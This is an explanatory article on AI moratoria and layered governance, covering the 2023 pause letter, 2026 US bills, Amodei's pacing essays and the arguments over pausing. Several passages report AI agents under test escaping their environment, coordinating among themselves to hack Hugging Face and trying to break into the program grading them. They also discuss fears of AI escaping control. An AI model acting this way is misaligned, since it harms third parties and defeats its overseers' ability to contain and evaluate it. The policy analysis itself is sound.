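# Moratoria and layered governance for AI: what they require and how they are argued for

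## What AI moratoria and layered governance are

An AI moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training new AI models, releasing them, using them for a certain purpose, or building the data centres they run on. It ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Layered governance divides the oversight of AI among several bodies, such as the company that builds a model, outside auditors, the state and international institutions, so that one body can catch what another misses. Campaigners and legislators often propose the two together, so that the layers can be built during the halt. That pairing reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most capable systems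 for at least six months. No laboratory did, but the idea returned in 2026 in bills before the US Congress.

### Moratorium, ban, licence, slowdown

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no planned end. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by risk and bans the riskiest category with no expiry date. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) explains that this category includes social scoring by governments.

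Campaigners do not always observe this distinction. In its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute called for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Because the prohibition would end once those conditions were met, the proposal is strictly a moratorium, though possibly a very long one. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on the most powerful systems until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

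A licence requirement makes an activity conditional on official permission, so a developer that satisfies the regulator can go ahead while others wait. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A moratorium stops careful and careless developers alike, and good safety work doesn't let anyone restart early unless the exit condition allows it. However, a licensing office that approves nothing has in effect imposed a moratorium.

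In a voluntary slowdown, the company itself decides to stop or to go slower. In the 2023 Brookings commentary *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, UCLA professor John Villasenor accepted that companies and universities may set their own pace and objected only to a halt imposed by the government. Some developers have promised in writing to pause under certain conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The paper calls the commitment clear but says the company should tie it to defined thresholds, to prevent disputes about whether the condition has been met. As these promises stand, each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

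### Four things a pause can stop

Training is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable. A pause on training holds the frontier (the most capable models in existence) roughly where it is, while people remain free to use existing models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market. Rule-makers need some measure of size to separate the training runs that must stop from those that may continue. The institute suggested the total computation in a run, which it considered a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system will be. A rule based on this measure sets a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which the rule applies. Legislators have since written such thresholds into bills. Broadband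 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) gives a threshold of 10^26 operations for both a failed Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives.

Deployment means making a model available to the public, to paying customers or to the developer's own staff. The clearest recent halt to deployment came on 12 June 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic publicly released its model Claude Fable 5. According to Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted that only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had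 prompted the order, and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Perez describes the directive as covering access to the two models, not the training of new ones.

A halt on public release does not stop a company from using its best model internally, for example in its own research. Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders see no product launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) focuses on this gap, and its central recommendation is that companies evaluate their systems before using them internally as well as before selling them.

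A rule can also stop one use of AI and leave the same model available for everything else. The EU's prohibition on social scoring does this. So would the global ban on using AI to make biological weapons that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Scripps News. Both are bans, but a pause could cover the same use and include a condition for lifting it.

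The last target is data centre construction. A halt to construction does not ban any particular model, but it limits the computing power later available for training and deployment. Supporters of such measures often have concerns other than how AI systems behave, mainly the electricity and water that data centres use. In the midterm elections of November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though not every restriction is a halt. Some people support both causes. William Lawrence, whom Michigan voters elected to the House that month, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

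### Two meanings of "layers"

Layered governance in its institutional sense borrows from defence in depth, the engineering and security principle of using several safeguards because no single one is reliable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for technical controls against attackers that also applies to institutions. If each layer misses a problem with probability m, and the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. If a company's own tests, an outside auditor and a regulator each overlook one dangerous flaw in ten, together they overlook 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if the auditor only rereads the company's test results, those two layers fail together and the figure rises to one in a hundred. Three bodies may therefore provide only one or two layers of protection.

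Scholars divide the institutional layers in several ways. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) traces the language of layers to Gasser and Almeida, who in 2017 distinguished a social and legal layer (norms, regulation and legislation), an ethical layer (criteria and principles) and a technical layer (data governance and the accountability of algorithms). *A five-layer framework for AI governance* starts with laws written by governments and multilateral organisations, then adds detail through standards and certification. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the layers are levels of government, starting with domestic regulation, followed by enforcement between pairs of states through export controls and chip tracking, and then verification of a multilateral treaty. In this scheme, each level provides the foundation for the next, and a state that waited for the ideal treaty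 would leave a gap in the meantime.

The other sense of "layers" refers to the technology itself, which engineers and investors often picture as a stack. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) defines the main layers by what a firm supplies. The hardware layer covers processors, memory chips and networking equipment; the model layer covers developing, training and releasing models; and the application layer covers products that do tasks for end users, such as assistants. The paper also lists governance and security as further layers, so the two senses of the word can overlap.

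The two senses also overlap in substance. A chip that can prove how its owner has used it sits at the bottom of the technology stack, but its purpose is to let a regulator or treaty partner check that use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats such hardware as one layer of a defence in depth, without which the other safeguards would depend on something nobody can verify. From here on, "layered governance" means layers of institutions, and "technology layers" refers to the other sense.

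### The 2023 letter and its companion paper

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable by outsiders and joined by all the key actors. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

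During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for designing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols, and any system that followed them was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, developers would help policymakers set up regulators dedicated to AI, track large pools of computing power, and create a system of auditing, certification and legal liability.

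Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) filled in the second half of that programme for governments. Most of its seven recommendations belong to a recognisable layer. At the company level, developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for the harm their systems caused, meaning that no proof of fault would be needed. Accredited third-party auditors would examine high-risk systems before deployment, and would certify a system only if its developer had taken appropriate steps to reduce the risk and disclosed the risk that remained.

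The state had the largest role. The institute wanted national AI agencies based on a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek. These agencies would have the power to decide which systems need oversight, require impact assessments and act on the findings. Governments would also require a comprehensive risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of specialised computing power, and would monitor the use of data centres to enforce this. The international layer was the least detailed, with little beyond a proposal that national efforts should "eventually" come together in a dedicated international body.

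The other recommendations would give these layers tools and knowledge. They are more public money for safety research, standards for recognising AI-generated content, and watermarks inside models so that a developer could trace a leak such as the one that had just put Meta's LLaMA model on the open internet.

The institute argued for combining a pause with layered governance because governments deliberate slowly while laboratories produce new models quickly. By the time a regulator finishes its rules for one generation of systems, the next may already be in use. A pause, in the paper's phrase, would "hold the moving target still". The institute conceded that governments might not carry out all seven recommendations within six months, and it addressed them to policymakers whether or not the laboratories paused.

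The documents do not fix how long the halt should last. The letter calls for at least six months. The institute's companion paper describes the same call as one for a pause until laboratories have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

The laboratories did neither. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", although the letter had helped make fear of AI a respectable subject and governments had begun to act. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that an upcoming British summit on AI safety was now the best hope for slowing development. A year after the letter, when more than 30,000 people had signed it, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up".

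Parts of the layered programme fared better. Aguirre pointed to an order by President Biden that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, and the EU's AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, according to a Hoover Institution paper.

### The other "AI moratorium"

In American news in 2025, "AI moratorium" usually meant a plan for Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a number of years. Such a plan pauses regulation while AI development continues, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2023 letter proposed. Lawyers discuss it as preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The plan returned in June 2026 in a House draft, the Great American AI Act, with a three-year clause aimed at state laws on the development of AI models, as the Future of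 Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes.

### The pause returns in 2026

The original idea, a pause, returned on 4 June 2026, when Anthropic raised the possibility out of concern about AI systems that improve themselves. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) scorned the move. In July OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported that models under test had broken out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. According to Perez, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate during the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. Days after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.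 On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down, which the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the same day. That month company heads also signed an accord with President Trump, but it consists largely of voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bills in Congress included the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system after a serious incident, and three broader bills that Hashim and colleagues compared on 4 December. Each of the three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models. None of the bills had become law. Democrats had won both houses in November and were due to take control in January. In early December a new group, Irreplaceable,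 began a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good laws, much the same reason the Future of Life Institute gave in 2023.

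## The reasons given for a pause

Four reasons for a pause recur, from the 2023 letter to the campaigns of 2026. Safety work and law-making need time that competition does not allow. Some harms cannot be repaired, so control has to come first. No company can slow down alone, so all need a common rule. The public, rather than the companies, should set the pace. Each reason has a weak premise, and a good case for slowing down may be far from enough to justify stopping. The two documents that shaped the debate in 2026, a letter from employees of AI companies and an essay by Dario Amodei, both call for less than a pause.

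### The employees' letter

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

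By September, Fortune (2026) had counted more than 1,300 signatures on the letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter asks for a way to slow AI development but does not ask the government to use it yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought this was the cleverest thing about the wording, because people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, or about whether the time to act had come, could all sign a call to prepare.

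The signatories disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI commented that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned approach was better than a panicked response to a crisis. The signatures are therefore good evidence that people inside the laboratories want the option of slowing down, but not that they want to use it now.

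### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, with aims just as far from what its developers intended, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

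The essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that the evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops.
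2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. Amodei would start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause unlikely, because compliance would be so hard to verify.

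The essay's central claim is that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). Amodei also expects the time to help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and with more thorough testing.

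Amodei (2026) adds that pacing does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. He shares many of the campaigners' premises but draws a milder conclusion.

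### Time for safety work and law

The argument from time is that developers should hold back AI capabilities until safeguards catch up. Making a powerful system safe takes research, and governing it takes laws, regulators and trained staff. All of these are slow to produce, but competition pushes companies to release more capable models quickly. A model released before its safeguards are ready is more dangerous than one released after.

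The Future of Life Institute argued this way in 2023, and by 2026 so did people who run the laboratories. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the industry may have to pace development to leave "enough time for society to harden". In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He also hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards.

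The easiest premise to defend is that AI advances faster than governments respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Over roughly the same period, Congress passed none of the frontier AI bills before it.

The premise that extra time would make AI safer is weaker. Amodei himself thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to the technical half of the 2023 programme but not to the governance half, since a government could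 have set up a regulator or an auditing system that year without an advanced agent to study.

Amodei thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't. This strengthens the case for slowing down now but complicates the case for a long halt to training. The November essay describes AI systems as among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. If that is right, a halt would also hold back some of the tools that safety researchers and defenders would use. A short halt would hinder them little, because they could work with existing models, but a ten-year halt would leave them studying old ones.

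Amodei offers it as a judgement that an extra year or two would reduce the risk, without estimating the risk today or how far it would fall. The judgement also depends on the slowdown delaying critical capabilities by that much and on developers spending the time on alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

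The delays Anthropic has adopted alone are short compared with a year. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, a company would have to train 26 frontier models to delay progress by a year with 14-day waits, and just over four with 90-day waits. Most of the promised time would therefore have to come from the coordinated steps, which depend on governments.

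The employees' version of the argument is easier to defend because it rests on more modest claims. A way to slow or pause AI development is worth having if there is a fair chance of needing it, and it takes time to build. Someone who thinks today's pace is fine can accept both claims.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Courts usually deal with a dangerous product after it has hurt someone. The victim sues, the company pays, and its next product is safer. This works when the victims survive and a court can put a price on the loss. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over AI, would leave nobody to compensate and no chance to try again. So developers should not build a dangerous system until they can control it. The 2023 letter applied this reasoning when it demanded that systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt before work resumed. The philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed the general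 rule in 1979 that the bad prognosis takes precedence over the good one where the stakes are irreversible.

In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the public policy writer Aditya Sinha applies Jonas's rule to AI and compares it with relying on liability. The investor David Sacks argues that liability already makes companies pay for misaligned AI, and two chief executives added that customers would abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha answers that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, and because Hugging Face was not the customer, no customer's choice would have put a price on the damage. Sinha still calls liability the right instrument for such harm, but it applies only after the event, and nobody can insure against a catastrophe without a record of how often it happens.

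According to Fortune, the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These are informed opinions, and no data on past cases can show which is most accurate.

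That uncertainty exposes the argument to the objection made against Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it makes almost any pause look justified. Sinha points out that the party seeking the pause also asserts the size of the loss. The same reasoning could justify a crash programme if someone claimed a tiny chance that faster AI would avert some other catastrophe. To answer this objection, supporters have to show that the danger is more than a bare possibility and that a pause would reduce it.

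Since the Hugging Face attack, advocates of a pause no longer have to rely on thought experiments to argue that AI is dangerous, although the attack was far less serious than extinction. Whether a pause would reduce the danger depends on which developers it binds, because a halt by some does little about the systems that others keep building.

Delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei begins the September essay with his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. So the fact that a harm is permanent can't by itself settle whether to go ahead or stop. The case for a pause also depends on the claim that extinction is worse than any number of such deaths, because it would prevent everything that might have come afterwards. Many people accept that claim, but it is a value judgment that incident reports can't establish.

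Where the argument holds, it supports more than a slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to people driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote after the September essay that Amodei proposes slowing to about 50, when the only safe course is to stop the car. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait so inadequate that he should have said 85 instead of 50. The comparison also shows what Amodei could reply. A driver in fog is safe at any speed that lets the car stop within the distance the driver can see, so a slowdown could be enough if evaluators could see trouble far enough ahead and the companies would then stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible. Häggström's case for stopping depends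 on the premise that nobody knows where the edge is.

### Why no company stops first

Two laboratories might both be better off if both slowed down, but if only one does, it loses customers and investors to the other, and the dangerous system still gets built. Each therefore keeps going unless it can count on the other to slow down too. Supporters of a pause conclude that only a rule binding everyone can slow the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the game theory example in which two suspects betray each other although both would do better by keeping quiet. Commenting on the employees' letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

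The prisoner's dilemma is only one way a race can go. Sinha describes a model by researchers at the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players race for powerful AI. Four things determine what they do: the gap between their capabilities, how much the winner gains, how much a loss of control would cost, and how sure they are that the prize exists. The model has four outcomes:

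| Outcome | What the players do | What a common rule would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Little, since neither wants to race |
| Trust | Both prefer to pause but each fears the other will cheat | Let each side check on the other |
| Preemption | Both race | Make racing cost more than it gains |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up | Bind the laggard, or change its mind |

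The last column is inferred from the model's outcomes and affects how a rule should be designed. If the companies are in the Trust case, good inspection may be enough. In Preemption, inspection would only confirm that everyone is racing, and the rule would need penalties. Talk of a decisive prize makes agreement harder. President Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins amounts to setting the winner's gain at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement in the model.

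AI Impacts doubts that the companies are as stuck as they claim. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei, who run several of the leading laboratories, all say that competition forces them on and that AI is a huge and imminent danger. AI Impacts asks what would stop the four from pausing together if they discussed it and wanted to. Sacks, on the other side of the debate, made the related point that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down.

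Competition law is one obstacle to a voluntary pause. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be forming an illegal cartel, which is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. Opposition from other companies is another. Sinha reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the President and blocked a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace AI development because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

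But the premise that no company can slow down alone is too strong. Anthropic has delayed a training run by six weeks without a rule requiring it, and a company with a long lead could delay longer. Amodei's plan relies on such a lead over China. He opposes slowing down unilaterally while Chinese laboratories keep racing, and he wants controls on chip exports to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. This would give them what he calls "breathing room", quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Sinha replies that in the Leuven model the laggard stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. By Sinha's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

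The argument that a careful company will fall behind if it halts alone is sound when the halt lasts longer than any company's lead. Only a rule that also binds its rivals, including foreign ones, can prevent that outcome. The argument is weak when the leading company delays for only weeks or months.

### Who should set the pace

Everyone will live with the consequences of advanced AI, and people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Company executives answer to shareholders, so the public and its representatives should decide how fast the technology is developed. Laura Weidinger, an employee who signed the July letter, commented that a mindless race without assurances that the technology serves the public interest stands in the way of introducing it intentionally. Amodei also writes that society must have a say and that pacing would give it more time to deliberate.

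The argument that the public should decide doesn't establish what it should decide, and the public might well prefer faster development. The argument supports a pause only if development would otherwise settle the matter before the public had a chance to decide. Supporters can argue that it would, since a technology is hard to withdraw once companies and governments depend on it. But they also have to account for elected leaders who have rejected the proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that, after the September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". In November, by contrast, American voters passed dozens of measures to restrict data centres. Anyone who wants the public to decide has to choose which of these responses counts as the public's answer.

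The same premise about companies underlies the best-known objection to Amodei's plan, which is that a company-led slowdown will serve the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei means what he says. But Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. In Karpf's reading, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

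Karpf's sharpest objection is that the evaluators would not be independent of Anthropic. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, but the government requires that supervision and backs it with heavy fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of an Anthropic salary will sooner or later apply for a job there, and that one who earns a matching salary will be living on money from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Events since then have given his worry some support. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The magazine also argues that regulation would crush small competitors under costs that only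 rich companies can meet.

Sinha adds a historical reason for suspicion, the economist George Stigler's theory that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and has it run for the industry's benefit. A rule that requires a certificate for each level of capability could keep the companies in their current ranking. But Sinha also sees a weakness in this account, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company does not usually capture a government that is punishing it.

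The charge of self-interest is a good reason to distrust voluntary arrangements. It is not a reason to think that AI is safe, or that slowing down would not make it safer, because people who profit from a proposal may still be right about the danger. It also does not count against a halt that the state orders and enforces, which would hurt the leading companies more than anyone. Karpf concludes that the industry should not write its own rules, and he endorses the view that the US Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers to hold companies liable much more aggressively.

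### Where the Brookings authors stand

Scholars writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disagree about these arguments, and their views are their own. Villasenor opposed a government moratorium on AI training in 2023. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West (2026) accept pauses only if they come with oversight. Tom Wheeler (2026) wants public regulation.

In Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), Mark MacCarthy accepted that developing generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on alignment, which is most of the argument from irreversible harm. But he denied that such systems were close. He argued that scaling seemed to be giving diminishing returns, cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers doubted that it would lead to general intelligence, and saw "not a shred of evidence"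 that AI agents could soon do AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. He concluded that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, while continuing the everyday work on misaligned systems that might later help with the larger problem.

MacCarthy's factual claims are now out of date. Within about a year, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and helping to build its own successors. His principle still holds, but it now supports the opposite conclusion. He wrote that measures to protect human safety would become necessary as systems approached general intelligence, so a reader who accepts the principle and updates the facts should want those measures now. They need not include a pause, since MacCarthy did not propose one.

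Brookings returned to the subject in September 2026 with a round-table by scholars from across the institution, *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026). West also discussed the current safety proposals with Wheeler and Bill Galston on the Brookings technology podcast, in the episode *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026).

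### Is the pause itself worth anything?

People who accept all four arguments can still disagree about a pause during which nothing gets built. Amodei would consider it nearly worthless. He insists that pacing must not become an empty exercise, and he objected to the 2023 proposal because it had no good use for the time. The Future of Life Institute's programme of that year also justified the halt by what people would build during it. On this view, a pause is useful for the time it provides, and pausing too early wastes that time.

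Others value the delay for its own sake. If for a year nobody builds a system that could escape control, no such system escapes that year, whatever researchers and legislators do. Häggström's stopped car is safe even if the driver does nothing while it is stopped. People with this view have no reason to wait for the moment when a pause would be most productive, and some reason not to, because waiting works only if the companies recognise that moment and stop on time.

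Kokotajlo's proposal includes some of both. It would prohibit a rapid explosion of capabilities driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. It would also require developers to publish what happens in their frontier training data centres, including their training methods, to speed up the science of safety. The delay would be useful on its own, but publication would make it more so.

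People can sign the same letter calling for a pause for two different reasons without noticing that they disagree, because the difference appears only when someone proposes to end the pause. Those who wanted time to build safeguards will be ready to resume once the evaluators are in place and the regulator is operating. Those who wanted to keep a dangerous system from existing will ask for proof that people can control it, even if that takes decades.

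## Deciding what is paused

Whatever its purpose, a pause needs a written definition of what it forbids. Companies need to know before they start work whether it is legal, and officials need to be able to prove violations afterwards. Vague wording makes both difficult, and it is hardest to defend when violators can be sent to prison.

John Villasenor counted the difficulty of defining what to pause among the main problems with the 2023 proposal. In his Brookings commentary, he asked how large a system would have to be before a moratorium covered it, which metric would define size, who would measure it, and whether any wording could avoid loopholes. He also asked whether the halt would extend beyond training to related technologies, some of which might let people build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training. The 2023 letter left most of these questions open. Legislators have since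 had to decide what their rules cover, and they have variously based them on the computation used in training, what a model can do, what people use it for, or the building that houses the chips.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Casar uses two of these lines, one for a temporary pause and the other for a permanent ban. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Neither has become law, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Supporters are likely to keep pursuing the idea. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1".

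The House bill's pause would cover advanced AI systems, which the bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

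Products already on the market could therefore stay there, which is the basis for Casar's assurance that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but their developers could not change them. A company that needed to add a filter, as Anthropic did in June, would have to argue that a separate filter does not modify the system. A drafter who wants to allow safety repairs needs to write an exception for them, and to keep it narrow because a company could describe almost any improvement as a repair.

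The permanent ban covers AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in most domains and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists the forbidden acts as developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such a system. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans "AI building AI".

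The 10^25 threshold would determine which systems need a licence after the pause, as well as which are paused, so an error in it would last well beyond the pause. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit plans to the department before development, give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities, and wait for final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled.

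The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its charter and surrender its technology to the government for destruction. The sponsors call the sanction for companies the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and never do business again.

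### Counting operations

A compute threshold has one great practical advantage, which is that a developer can work out in advance which side of it a training run will fall on. Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose this one achieves 40 percent of its maximum. In a day it does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 operations.

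Reaching 10^25 operations then takes about 289,000 chip-days. A company with 10,000 such chips would cross the line on the 29th day, and one with 1,000 chips would need more than nine months. Nobody would use that much computing by accident, and an official with the company's chip count, the dates of the run and a reasonable estimate of utilisation could repeat the calculation and get close to the same answer.

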